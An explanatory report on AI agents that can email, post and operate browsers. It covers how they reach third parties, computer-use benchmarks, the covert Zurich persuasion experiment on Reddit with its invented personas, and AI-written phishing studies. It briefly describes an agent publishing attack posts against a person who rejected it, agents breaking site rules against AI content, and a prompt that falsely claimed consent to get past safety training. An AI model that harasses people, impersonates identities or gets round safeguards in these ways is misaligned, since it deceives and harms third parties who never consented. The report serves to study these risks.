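# AI agents with email, social media and messaging access, and their influence on third parties

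## How AI agents reach people other than their users

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. Its output triggers actions in other software, and the results come back to it as new input, until it finishes the task or someone stops it. Since 2024, AI companies and many hobbyists have given such agents access to mailboxes, web browsers and social media accounts. With this access, an agent can write to people who never chose to deal with it and write about them in public.

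With a chatbot, the person the model might influence is the person typing, but an agent can also influence other people. AI Weirdness, a blog about the odd behaviour of machine learning systems, describes an agent as a text generator whose output feeds directly into another program, so nobody needs to read the text before it takes effect. That program might run a web search, delete a file or email a stranger.

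### One task, done by a chatbot and by an agent

When a homeowner with a leak asks a chatbot to "find me three quotes for a roof repair", the chatbot only answers with text. It may list local roofers, explain what a fair price looks like and draft an enquiry. The homeowner reads the answer, ignores whatever looks wrong and decides whether to write to anyone. If the draft exaggerates the damage, no roofer sees it unless the homeowner sends it.

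An agent built on the same model, but with access to email, does the job itself. It searches for roofers, emails five of them, answers a question about the pitch of the roof, follows up with the two who have not replied, and gives the homeowner three prices. The homeowner only types one line and reads a short list, but five businesses have received emails from a piece of software, and one of them may have sent somebody to look at the house.

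The homeowner here is the **user**, who has agreed to deal with the agent and gives it its task. The **operator** is the company that set up the assistant and chose its tools and accounts. One person can be both, such as a programmer who runs an agent at home. The roofers are **third parties**, because an agent's message or post affects them and they are neither its user nor its operator. A third party doesn't have to receive anything from the agent. If the agent posts a review that names a roofer, that roofer and everyone who reads the review and hires someone else are third parties.

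An **outbound tool** is any tool that lets an agent send, post or publish something to people other than its user. Examples include a mailbox and a comment box, but not a web search.

A model's **deployment configuration** covers the tools, accounts, permitted recipients, message volume, memory and human approval it runs with. Two assistants can use the same model but have very different configurations, so the model's name isn't enough to determine what an assistant can do to a roofer. One writes drafts that wait for the homeowner's approval, while the other writes to any address it finds, sends hundreds of messages a day and keeps notes on how each recipient responded.

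### The direct connection

A language model only produces output, so something has to turn that output into an email. Where an agent has a direct connection to a mailbox or messaging service, a program that developers often call a harness does this work. The sequence usually runs like this:

1. The operator writes a description of the tool: a name such as "send email", a sentence on what it does, and the fields it needs (recipient, subject, body). The harness puts this description into the model's input together with the user's request.
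2. The model produces a short structured block that names the tool and fills in the fields. Nothing has left the building yet.
3. The harness reads the block, applies whatever rules the operator has set and passes the message to the mail service, along with a digital key that the owner of the mailbox granted earlier.
4. The mail service accepts the message or returns an error. Either way the harness adds the outcome to the model's input.
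5. When the roofer answers, the harness fetches the reply and adds that too. The model reads it and produces its next output.

Posting to a social network works in the same way, with a "post" tool in place of a "send" tool.

An operator can intervene between steps 2 and 3, because every message passes through ordinary code that can hold it, log it or refer it to a person. But the loop can also run without a person, and then only the software limits how fast the agent sends messages. AI Weirdness reports that its author received six unsolicited emails from an agent within a minute. At that rate, an agent running around the clock would send 8,640 a day.

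Because the agent uses the key in step 3, the mail service treats the message as sent by the mailbox's owner, and the recipient sees the owner's name on it. In step 5, the roofer's reply enters the same stream of text as the homeowner's instructions. A dishonest correspondent can plant instructions in a reply in the hope that the model will follow them, which security researchers call prompt injection. A third party can therefore be the attacker as well as the one at risk.

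The usual precaution with agents is to run them in a sandbox, a closed environment that contains only files the user doesn't mind losing and commands that can't do lasting damage. According to AI Weirdness, an agent that can email real people or post on other people's websites is no longer in a sandbox. A user can restore a deleted file from a backup, but nobody can undo a message's effect on someone who has already read it.

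### Working a website through the screen

A computer-use agent operates websites and apps through the screen, so it needs no dedicated connection to them. The harness takes a picture of the screen and sends it to the model. The model returns an action, such as a click at certain coordinates or a string of text to type. The harness performs the action with a virtual mouse and keyboard, takes a new picture, and repeats the cycle. To contact a roofer for a homeowner, the agent opens the firm's website, finds the contact form, types in the homeowner's name and a description of the leak, and clicks "submit".

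Computer use appeals to developers because it spares them much of the work of connecting a model to other software. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026), a report on the launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, contrasts the older practice of building a separate integration for every application with a model that moves through browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person does. Google has also announced a built-in computer-use tool for its general model Gemini 3.5 Flash, in *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash* (Quiros, 2026). *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see your screen, use your computer* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that this ability previously required a dedicated model.

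Browser access matters to third parties because it gives an agent an open-ended set of ways to contact them. An operator who withholds an email tool but supplies a browser logged in to a webmail account has still given the agent email. The agent can also use the browser to reach contact forms, comment sections, marketplace chats and the tip lines of public bodies. Messages sent through a browser are also harder to police. When an agent uses a dedicated messaging tool, the harness receives a labelled request to send, but in a browser it receives a click at a screen position and has to infer from context which of hundreds of similar clicks will send or post a message.

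### How well agents work a computer

A model sending a message through a direct connection has to do little more than fill in three fields, so the informative test results are those for operating a computer through its screen. Most of these results come from one family of benchmarks. *OSWorld* (2024) set up a real computer environment with 369 tasks in ordinary applications and used scripts to check whether each was completed correctly. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 14.9% of them in October 2024, and its successor reached 28.0% in February 2025, according to the technology site Greverse.

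The OSWorld team later issued a corrected version of its benchmark, OSWorld-Verified, and runs models on it under uniform conditions. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* reproduces the results. The best single model in July 2025, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 43.9%. People score about 72.4%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed them with 75% in March 2026, as Future Humanism (2026) reported. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0%, and an agent system from Intelligence Indeed, which can write code as well as click, had reached 90.2%.

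The tasks in that benchmark are short. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) replaced them with 108 long workflows that run across several applications, use specialised software and end in a detailed check of the final state. According to the benchmark tracker Steel.dev, the median workflow takes a person about 1.6 hours, and agents make roughly 318 tool calls on average, against about 30 in the original. Other benchmarks test browser use, and Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards* lists them alongside the desktop tests. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also reports a result for BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online.

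| Test | What the agent has to do | Best result | System and date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 369 short desktop tasks | 90.2% | Intelligence Indeed's agent, July 2026 | Yutori |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 108 long desktop workflows | 77.9% with partial credit, 41.7% without | Claude Fable 5.1, by early September 2026 | Steel.dev |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 tasks on 136 live websites | 97.7% | Hark, August 2026 | Yutori |
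| MyPCBench | 184 assistant tasks on a desktop with logged-in accounts | 62.0% | Claude Opus 4.8, July 2026 | Yutori |
| BrowseComp | Finding hard-to-locate facts on the web | 91.5% | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI |

Workflows in the OSWorld 2.0 row average about 27 checkpoints. The partial score is the share of checkpoints the agent reached, while the strict score counts only workflows in which it passed every checkpoint. Anthropic also ran Fable 5.1 on modified tasks with modified grading. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 69.2%, both with partial credit on a subset that works without the internet, so a ranking of the three would mean little. Excluding the modified run, the best strict score that Steel.dev lists is 32.0%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better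 computer use, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists improvements in vision, which agents need to read a screen.

Filling in a roofer's contact form is a short task on a live website, the kind that the best agents now nearly always complete. Running a convincing account for weeks is closer to the long workflows, where agents still miss something in most attempts. The low strict scores are not very reassuring, because an agent that fails a two-hour task at checkpoint 20 may have sent all its emails by checkpoint 12. The roofers will then have received the messages even though the homeowner gets no usable result.

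None of these benchmarks measures influence. OSWorld 2.0 runs on websites that the testers host themselves, so nobody outside receives anything, and a script that checks whether a form was submitted doesn't assess whether its text was honest or would have convinced anyone. The scores show that agents can reach people, but finding out whether they change what people think requires other experiments.

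The same tables do show that a model's score depends heavily on the setup around it, and this lesson carries over directly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 42.9% of the OSWorld-Verified tasks with 15 steps per task, 58.1% with 50 steps and 62.9% with 100. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 72.1% by itself and 81.5% inside an agent system from the company Pointer. Safety results also depend on the setup. In OpenAI's internal test of computer-use tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, the rate of bad outcomes for the older GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 22.0% to 4.3% when an automatic reviewer checked its actions. A single figure for what a model can or will do is therefore incomplete without a description of the setup.

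### What current products can send

The most limited arrangement is help with drafting. Google's Gemini assistant in Gmail summarises long threads and drafts or polishes messages. *Google brings Gemini email summaries and writing tools to more Gmail users* (Sood, 2026) reports that Google extended both functions to many more workplace and school accounts in November 2026. The account holder decides whether to send each message, so the assistant is still a chatbot in the terms used above.

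GPT-6 Astra goes further than the Gmail feature because it operates the screen itself. OpenAI lists among its uses filling in online forms, updating customer records, organising a calendar and drafting summaries in the user's email. Paying ChatGPT subscribers can use it, but in large organisations an administrator has to switch it on. When it drafts an email, it can click the send button as easily as it can type in the text field. Its training and the confirmation rules that OpenAI applies in its own products keep it from sending the email unasked. The online forms it fills in also nearly always go to another person.

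Google's computer-use tool in Gemini 3.5 Flash is a component rather than a finished assistant. According to Gangwar, developers and business customers can use it to build their own agents. Whoever builds an agent this way becomes its operator and makes the decisions about accounts and recipients that OpenAI makes for ChatGPT.

Some agents have their own email accounts. In October 2026 Google presented Gemini Agents, an always-on "universal agent for work" that gets its own Gmail account (Hale, 2026, *Google reveals Gemini Agents*). This could be more honest than sending the agent's messages under an employee's name, depending on the name that recipients see. They can tell that "Purchasing assistant (AI)" is an agent, but "Anna from Purchasing" would mislead them. A separate account also gives the agent a lasting presence, with an address book and a history, and the agent can keep corresponding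 while the people who set it up are asleep.

So far, public posting comes more from agents that individuals run for themselves. AI Weirdness mentions agents that submit code and wiki pages to sites whose rules forbid AI contributions, and one that published blog posts attacking a person who had turned it away.

### What still stops them

To open its own account, an agent has to get through sign-up. Many sites present a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software, and they also check signals such as network address and mouse movement. The puzzles made sense when software could not read a screen. Against models that beat people on desktop tasks, the puzzle is probably the weakest part of the check, and the background signals matter more.

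Phone verification instead tests whether the person or agent signing up has access to a phone number. The site texts a code to the number, and they have to enter it. An agent can't get a number through browser skills alone, but its operator can buy one. The check therefore limits how many accounts someone can open cheaply, but does little to stop an operator with a budget or a user who enters the code for the agent.

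Spam filters judge a message and its sender together. They check whether the sending server is authorized to send mail for the domain in the address, how earlier recipients treated mail from the same source, and whether thousands of near-identical copies are going out at once. Language models weaken the last signal because they can word every message differently. The first two still work against a new domain that suddenly starts emailing strangers.

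Companies that run mail services can also control how agents access them. Fraga (2026), in *Google quer controlar como agentes de IA acessam o Gmail*, reported in November 2026 that Google requires agents to reach Gmail and its other workplace applications through interfaces that Google manages. Developers objected to the costs and restrictions. A rule like this lets the mail provider see that software is acting, which an ordinary login does not.

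These barriers screen new accounts and unknown senders, so they miss an agent that works from the user's own mailbox. The user passed the sign-up checks years ago, the phone number is on file, and the address has a long record of ordinary mail. An agent that writes under a real person's name is therefore the best placed to get a message through.

### How a third party differs from a user

A user has agreed to use the agent, even if only by accepting terms without reading them. The user opened the program, knows it is software and can close it. A third party, such as a roofer the agent messages, has not agreed to anything and may not know the sender is software. The roofer spends time reading the message before having any chance to consent.

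Recipients often do not learn that an AI agent wrote to them. A roofer who gets a sad story about a leaking nursery can discount it if they know a machine wrote it, but probably will not if they believe it came from a worried parent. The blogger behind AI Weirdness could tell that an AI had written to her because six emails arrived within a minute. An agent that waited an hour between messages would not have given that sign, so the cases people notice are likely to be the clumsy ones. Complaint counts are therefore a poor guide to how much agents are sending.

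A chatbot influences one user per conversation, and the user has to come to it. An agent picks its own recipients and can write to thousands, so a message can be effective even if few of them do what it asks. If one stranger in 200 does so, a rate that would be poor for a sales conversation, then 50 people will act on a message sent to 10,000. Small effects can therefore matter more for an agent than for a chatbot, particularly when the agent tailors each message and drops the versions that get no answer.

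People can also trust a message because of who appears to have sent it. When an agent writes to the user's colleagues or relatives from the user's own address, they read the message in light of what they know about the user. They may act on a request that they would have refused from a stranger. The user might have been able to correct a false impression, but may never see what the agent sent.

A user who dislikes what an agent does can change its instructions, look at its log or cancel the subscription, but a roofer contacted by a homeowner's agent can do none of these. He may not know which company's model wrote to him or who the operator is, which leaves him only the homeowner to complain to, who may be equally surprised. Someone an agent writes *about* is even worse off, because the post can circulate for weeks before they see it.

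### Persuasion, manipulation and claims of safety

**Persuasion** means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether fairly or unfairly. For example, an agent persuades a roofer if it truthfully tells him that two competitors have quoted less and he lowers his price in response.

**Manipulation** is influence that works by deceiving people, pressuring them or exploiting their weaknesses. The agent manipulates the roofer if it invents the two competing quotes, or if it notices that he is short of work and threatens him with a bad review. Some cases are less clear. An agent that signs with the homeowner's name and never mentions that it is software has not lied about the roof. Whether it has deceived the roofer depends on how he would have treated the enquiry had he known, and people disagree about how much that should count when the job and the customer are both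 real.

A **safety case** is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power, where the company that wants to run a plant has to make the argument and a regulator examines it. In the part called an **inability argument**, the developer argues that the model could not cause a given harm even if it tried. For instance, a developer might cite tests in which its model failed to change people's minds when instructed to. How well that result applies outside the test depends on the tools, recipients and oversight in the test. A volunteer in a chat window is in a very different position from a roofer reading an email from a customer.

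Evidence about an agent's influence can show that the agent tried to influence someone, that the attempt reached the person, or that it changed what the person did, and it is easy to mistake one for the next. Suppose an agent writes a roofer an email containing an invented price quote. The agent's log is enough to prove the attempt, even if the harness blocks the email. Showing that the email reached the roofer takes a delivery record or a reply. Showing that it changed the roofer's price requires knowing what the roofer would have charged without it. In practice, that means comparing many roofers who got such an email with many who did not, and very few incidents reported in the news include such a comparison.

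## The covert experiment on Reddit's r/changemyview

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich tried to measure how often messages written by language models change people's minds. They ran the experiment on Reddit, a discussion site, without telling the site or the recipients. These recipients were third parties, though the messages came from a pipeline run by people rather than an autonomous agent. The researchers chose the forum, set up the accounts, wrote the instructions and approved every message.

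### The forum and its deltas

Reddit consists of communities called subreddits, which volunteer moderators run under their own rules. In r/ChangeMyView, which had about 3.8 million subscribers at the time, a user posts an opinion and asks others to argue against it. Direct replies must challenge at least part of the opinion, but replies further down the thread may agree with it. A poster who finds a comment convincing awards it a "delta", after the Greek letter that stands for change in mathematics. *I understand your perspective* (2026), a study of persuasion based on the forum's archive, explains that a program called DeltaBot then posts a comment in the thread recording who earned the delta.

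Researchers like the forum because it is one of the few places where people state in public that somebody has changed their mind. But a delta can mean several things. *Change My View?* (2026), another study of the archive, separates full reversals from modifications of a view and from concessions, in which the poster grants a good point but keeps the opinion. The Zurich team's write-up includes an example from a thread arguing that teachers of hard-to-staff subjects should earn more. One delta came with thanks for raising factors the poster had ignored, which may be no more than politeness. Another came with agreement that all teachers should be paid better, which is at least a revised position.

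### How the pipeline worked

The team described its method in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, which it wrote before the experiment was over. Each new post on the forum went through seven steps:

1. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with access to web search, checked whether the post could be answered without knowledge of events after December 2023, when the training data of the oldest model ended. The team dropped posts that failed.
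2. A program assigned the post at random to one of three conditions: generic, personalised or community style. It balanced the groups by topic and by how easy the posts were to read.
3. In the personalised condition only, a language model read up to 100 of the poster's most recent posts and comments and guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
4. Models wrote 16 candidate replies. For the generic and personalised conditions the team used a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. For community style it used a version of GPT-4o that it had trained further on comments that had earned deltas.
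5. Another model compared the candidates in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, until one was left.
6. A researcher read the winning reply to make sure that it was not harmful or unethical.
7. A "semi-automated" account posted it after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes and never less than ten.

The models did not run in an agent loop. They did not select their targets, receive feedback on their replies or use it to adjust the next one. Press reports put the total at 1,783 comments in four months, or about 15 a day, which is few enough for a person to read them all.

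Two of the instructions given to the models became notorious. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces at length the profiling prompt, which instructed the model to act as an expert investigator and look for regional slang, mentions of local sports teams, references to college or retirement, and the political subreddits a person visited. The prompt also falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, so the model need not worry about ethics or privacy. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, treat this statement as a way to get around the models' safety training. That reading is reasonable, although nobody outside the team knows whether the models would have refused without the statement. A model cannot check such a claim, because all its information about the situation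 comes from the operator.

In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, Willison quotes the other instruction, from a prompt that the researchers had planned to use. It prohibited deception and lies about facts and real events, but allowed the model to invent a persona and describe that persona's past experiences. This distinction is almost meaningless on this forum, because personal experience serves as evidence. When someone arguing about domestic violence mentions working in a shelter, readers who believe it give the argument more weight.

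### What the researchers reported

By the time of the abstract, the accounts had replied to 1,061 posts. The team discarded every post that was later deleted, which left 478. For each condition it reported the share of replies that received a delta:

| Condition | Delta rate | 95% confidence interval | Percentile among regular commenters | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 0.180 | 0.13 to 0.25 | 99th | 98th |
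| Generic | 0.168 | 0.12 to 0.23 | 98th | 96th |
| Community style | 0.090 | 0.05 to 0.14 | 88th | 75th |
| Human baseline | 0.027 | 0.02 to 0.03 | – | – |

Regular commenters here are people who had written at least 30 comments on the forum in the previous year. The experts among them had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.

The experiment found no detectable benefit from personalising replies, but it was too small to rule out a substantial one. The gap between personalised and generic replies was 1.2 percentage points, or about two deltas if the three groups were of about equal size, with some 160 posts each. A rough calculation from the published rates is compatible with anything from a loss of seven points to a gain of more than nine. Press coverage emphasised the personalised condition because it came first. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users,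 scrapped study after backlash* put its "highest persuasive power" in a heading, a claim the confidence intervals don't support.

The experiment also tested a weak form of personalisation. The models received five coarse guesses about a stranger, and the abstract gives no accuracy figure for them. An agent with access to a user's mailbox may have years of correspondence with the person it is writing to, so the Zurich result is a poor guide to what it could do with that information.

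Further training on comments that had won deltas roughly halved the community-style model's success rate, from 0.168 to 0.090. Imitating the style of successful commenters evidently did not reproduce whatever made the general models effective, although the difference only just exceeds what chance might produce in samples of this size.

### Three to six times better than people?

The abstract's most quoted claim is that the AI replies were three to six times as persuasive as the human baseline. The arithmetic is correct, since 0.090 is about three times 0.027 and 0.168 is about six times. But the comparison between AI and people is much weaker than the comparison between kinds of AI reply, because the team randomly assigned posts to its three AI conditions and assigned none to human writers. The baseline is what other users of the forum achieved.

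Those users were not writing under the same conditions as the pipeline. Some write a quick line, and some arrive when the discussion is nearly over, whereas the pipeline produced 16 drafts and posted the one that a judge preferred. The published replies were also long, with a median of 226 words in the archive that Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) later analysed in *How Far Did They Go?*. The experiment's researchers addressed part of this problem. They report that their results held when they controlled for how soon a comment followed the post, and they compared their conditions with experienced users as well as the whole forum. The generic and personalised replies still ranked near the top when compared with experienced users. That is better evidence than the headline ratio, though the experienced users presumably posted their first draft rather than the best of 16.

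The best-of-16 comparison is an unfair test of whether a model argues better than a person, but a fair test of what somebody with a few accounts and a small budget could do, because 15 extra drafts cost next to nothing and any serious operator would generate them.

The team's counting rule raised people's measured success rate. It counted only direct replies to a post, and credited a reply if a delta appeared anywhere in the discussion below it. Counting all comments gives a far lower rate. *I understand your perspective* used an archive of social and political posts in which 7,254 of 864,890 comments (0.8%) had contributed to a delta.

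The deleted posts are a bigger difficulty. The team excluded 583 of its 1,061 posts, or 55%, because they were later deleted or removed, in many cases presumably after the AI had replied. These posts are unlikely to resemble the rest, since someone who deletes a post in irritation, or whose post the moderators remove, has probably not awarded many deltas. The published rates imply about 70 deltas on the remaining 478 posts. In the worst case, where the excluded posts yielded no deltas, the overall rate would fall from about 15% to under 7%, which is still roughly two and a half times the human baseline. The exclusion matters less if the researchers also removed deleted posts from the human figures, but *Can AI Change Your View?* does not mention that they did.

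Alpert and Adams add that some of the posters may have been bots, in which case language models were persuading other language models. This could be true of some threads, but there is no estimate of how many. Bots could produce the result on their own only if there were many of them and they awarded deltas generously.

Willison first objected to the experiment on ethical grounds, and two days later raised a methodological objection to its false identities that is at least as damaging. Debaters who can invent a life story may do better than those who have to stick to their own, whether they are models or humans. Willison therefore questions whether the study compares models with humans at all. To test this, the team would have had to forbid personas in some randomly chosen replies or let human writers invent them in others, and it did neither. People on Reddit also lie about themselves, so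 the human baseline isn't free of invented stories, but it is hard to believe that they do it on this scale.

A delta is the poster's own public report of a changed view, given soon after reading the comment. This limits what a rate of 0.17 means, though it doesn't favour the AI accounts over people, since both collected the same kind of delta. Nobody went back to ask whether the change lasted a month or affected what anyone did. The experiment also has no data on the many users who read a thread without posting, and they may account for most of the influence.

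The experiment still supports a narrower finding, that a pipeline of 2024 models, free to invent personas, earned deltas considerably more often than ordinary commenters and probably more often than most good ones. The size of the difference and the reason for it are uncertain.

### Why the totals do not match

The researchers cited 137 deltas in their public defence of the experiment, and 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* (2025) puts the number of comments at 1,783. Together, these figures give a rate of 7.7%, less than half of the 17 or 18% in the abstract.

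The two rates have different denominators. The abstract's rate is based on posts that were still there at the end, while 1,783 is every comment the accounts made, including those on posts the researchers later excluded. A post's author can award a delta and then delete the post, so some of the 137 deltas probably belong to excluded posts. The abstract also predates the end of the experiment, but by a few weeks at most, so later comments can explain only part of the gap.

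Repeated replies in the same thread seem to have been rare, so they probably don't explain the difference between the counts. According to Jaidka and Ahmed, the archive that Reddit allowed the moderators to release contains 1,532 comments by 33 accounts in 1,515 threads, almost exactly one comment per thread. The archive covers five subreddits, so the accounts had also been active outside r/ChangeMyView, perhaps to look like ordinary users. No published breakdown connects the 1,061 posts, the 1,532 archived comments and the 1,783 comments reported in the press, so they can't be reconciled exactly. The 7.7% figure is a cautious choice for a single number because it leaves nothing out. It is nearly three times the human baseline, though the two aren't quite the same measure.

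### The invented people

One account posed as a man who had been abused by an adult woman when he was 15. Another posed as a Black man who thought that algorithms and media companies had inflated the Black Lives Matter movement. A third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. According to The Decoder, others posed as a former surrogate mother who opposed a ban on paid surrogacy, and as doctors, lawyers and veterans. Some personas were less dramatic but more detailed. An account that argued about immigration claimed to be a centrist with a Hispanic wife, and gave her parents' immigration history and the views of two dissenting aunts.

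These examples come from moderators and journalists who were looking for the worst, so they do not show how common the practice was. To measure that, Jaidka and Ahmed had a language model, Llama 3.3, label every comment in the archive for claims about identity, appeals to authority and several kinds of faulty reasoning. In 42.9% of comments, the writer claimed an identity in the first person, such as a profession, an ethnicity or an experience. In 46.1%, the writer referred to an identity of the person being answered or of a group. About two thirds of comments contained at least one of the two.

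The 42.9% covers all comments that made a claim about the writer's own life, from a remark such as "I work in tech" to a fake trauma. The accounts had no jobs, families or pasts, so every such claim was false in the 657 comments that contained them.

According to the same analysis, about 93% of the comments disagreed with or corrected the poster and 73% conceded something, so most must have done both. Three quarters appealed to outside sources such as laws or research, and 65% to personal experience, while only 4% cited formal credentials. Many comments also used a vivid case to suggest that something was common (44%) or relied on how well a case fitted a stereotype (41%).

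Jaidka and Ahmed contrast this with earlier studies of human comments on the forum, in which most comments made no appeal to authority. The contrast is suggestive, but those studies used different threads and labelling, and Jaidka and Ahmed say that a comparison within the same threads has yet to be done. Their labelling model agreed with human raters on about 95% of the labels for faulty reasoning, but they acknowledge that their accuracy figures are an upper bound, because they had also used the test comments to revise the categories. The main limitation in studying persuasion is that the archive does not show which model or condition produced each comment. Nobody can therefore check whether comments with an invented life story won more deltas in any given condition, and Willison's objection remains open.

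### Who noticed

According to the abstract, forum users never said they suspected that an AI had written the comments. But the researchers later said that Reddit's automated filters had "shadowbanned" 21 of their 34 accounts. A shadowbanned account can keep posting, but other users no longer see its posts. A Reddit spokesperson told Research Live that the company had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure, which is consistent with the researchers' figure (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*).

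Anything those accounts posted to influence users after the ban reached nobody. This may also explain why the published figures seem inconsistent. Jaidka and Ahmed cite 6 to 12 deltas per account. At that rate, all 34 accounts would have earned at least 204, far more than the 137 the researchers counted. Thirteen accounts with ten or eleven deltas each would have earned about 137. The accounts that escaped the filters therefore probably earned nearly all of the deltas.

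Reddit caught 62% of the accounts, but the remaining 13 were enough to run the experiment. It evidently did not tell the forum's moderators what it had found, and they learned of the experiment only from the researchers. Tom Bartlett, who covered the story for The Atlantic, told NPR (2025) that he doubted anyone would have known if the researchers had not disclosed it. Reddit would dispute that for individual accounts, but it seems not to have known that they belonged to one project.

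### Disclosure and the dispute over consent

The researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after they had finished the experiment. More than a month of correspondence followed, according to The Atlantic's report in the AI Incident Database, and the moderators told the forum about the experiment on 26 April. They published the list of accounts but withheld the names of the researchers, who had asked for privacy, a request the moderators told 404 Media they found ironic.

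The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but defended the decision. They argued that r/ChangeMyView was an ethical place to test persuasion because its users ask for arguments against their own views. They said that telling users about the AI would have made the study unfeasible, that the subject was important enough to society to justify breaking the rule, and that the number of comments was negligible for a forum of that size. They also said that calling the accounts "bots" was misleading because a person had reviewed and posted every comment.

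The moderators answered that their users come to talk to people and had a right to know. In a reply quoted by Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, one of them distinguished research that observes a community from research that manipulates its members without asking. The forum had helped more than a dozen academic teams before, and it did not object when OpenAI tested its models on a downloaded copy of the discussions, which left the users alone. The moderators complained that the researchers had moved from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without a new ethical review. The team replied that it had used only broad demographic traits and taken steps to protect privacy. The Decoder notes that this doesn't fully match the team's preregistered plan, which called for the models to use personal information to sharpen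 their arguments.

The researchers' first argument has some merit. Unlike a homeowner or business that receives an unsolicited email, a person who posts on this forum has invited strangers to try to change their mind. But the invitation covers arguments and honest experience, and a survivor of abuse who posted there had not agreed to compare memories with an account whose memories were invented.

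Human review is a weaker defence, because it protects third parties only as far as the reviewer is willing to put those people's interests first. The researchers wrote that "none of the comments advocate for harmful positions". Yet The Decoder found an account that argued for killing people born with severe disabilities, and the abuse survivor persona passed the same review. The reviewers were running the experiment, so they had no reason to stop a comment they judged useful and harmless.

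Outside researchers mostly sided with the moderators. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, disagreed that the study was low-risk and called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University was more concerned about the forum itself, and asked whether its users would still trust that they were talking to other people. In a statement also in the AI Incident Database, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research counted the groups whose members the accounts had impersonated among those harmed.

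### What the university and Reddit did

According to the abstract, the university's ethics committee approved the study. The university, however, says that in April 2024 the committee reviewed a project of four studies on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate, and called the one involving chatbots in online forums "exceptionally challenging". The committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. Its opinions are not legally binding, and the researchers did not follow the last two recommendations.

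The university's response became stricter as the story spread. When the moderators first complained, its ethics commission issued the principal investigator a formal warning, but judged the risks minimal and suppression of the findings disproportionate. By the end of April, the university was promising a full investigation and a stricter review process, including consultation with online communities before such experiments. It also announced that the researchers had voluntarily decided not to publish.

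Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands against the university and the team. The company banned all the experiment's accounts. Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reported a month later that Reddit was stepping up its efforts to verify that users are human.

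The researchers eventually apologised without repeating their earlier justification. In a second message to the forum, quoted by Research Live, they said they regretted the distress they had caused and had permanently stopped using the data. The results are widely known from an anonymous abstract of a few pages, but the full paper, which might have explained the missing posts and the human baseline, will not appear. Other researchers can work only with the text of the comments.

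A later paper, *Reddit Conversation Laboratory*, partly counters the claim that such research has to be secret. It presents software that finds potential participants on Reddit, messages them, asks for their consent and only then starts a conversation with an AI chatbot. Researchers can use it to study Reddit users outside a laboratory without hiding from them that they are in a study. It can't fully replace the Zurich team's method, because people who have agreed to an experiment are on their guard in a way that the posters on r/ChangeMyView were not.

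## Experiments with unsolicited and covert AI messages

Unlike posters on r/ChangeMyView, people who are sent unsolicited messages have not asked anyone to change their minds. To be influenced, they must first receive the message, which means noticing and reading it, and then accept it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) takes these two steps from older research on public opinion. Most experiments on AI persuasion test only the second step, because they pay people to read. The email studies and one long field experiment do not fully ensure that people notice and read the messages.

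### Clicks on phishing emails

A phishing email poses as a legitimate message to get the recipient to click a link or hand over information. Fred Heiding, a researcher at Harvard, has tested AI-written phishing emails on people since 2023. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) describes the first test. When GPT wrote the emails, 30 to 44% of recipients clicked, compared with 69 to 79% for emails that people wrote using an expert method and 19 to 28% for generic phishing emails.

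*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) is usually cited as evidence that AI has caught up with human experts at phishing. The team recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities and offered each a $5 gift card or donation. Participants agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, but the sign-up form did not mention phishing or click tracking, which the team explained afterwards. The team randomly assigned them to four groups of about 25. The click rate was 12% in the control group, which got an ordinary scam email, 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails and 56% for AI emails that a person could correct.

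With groups this small, a measured rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate of about 35 to 73%. The AI emails clearly did better than the ordinary scam, but the "on par with experts" result is compatible with a gap of 25 points in either direction. The experts' emails also did at least 15 points worse than in 2023, which partly explains why the AI caught up. A journal version, Heiding (2026), *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate*, reports the same click rates, and its AI emails were still written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

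Participants in this experiment could ignore the message, unlike in most persuasion experiments. Only 60 of the 101 clicked or claimed their gift card within a week, and Heiding and colleagues suggest that some of the rest did not check their email regularly. The click rate among people who saw an email was therefore probably higher than 54% in the AI groups. Dividing the clicks by 60 would overstate it, though, because those 60 include everyone who clicked by definition.

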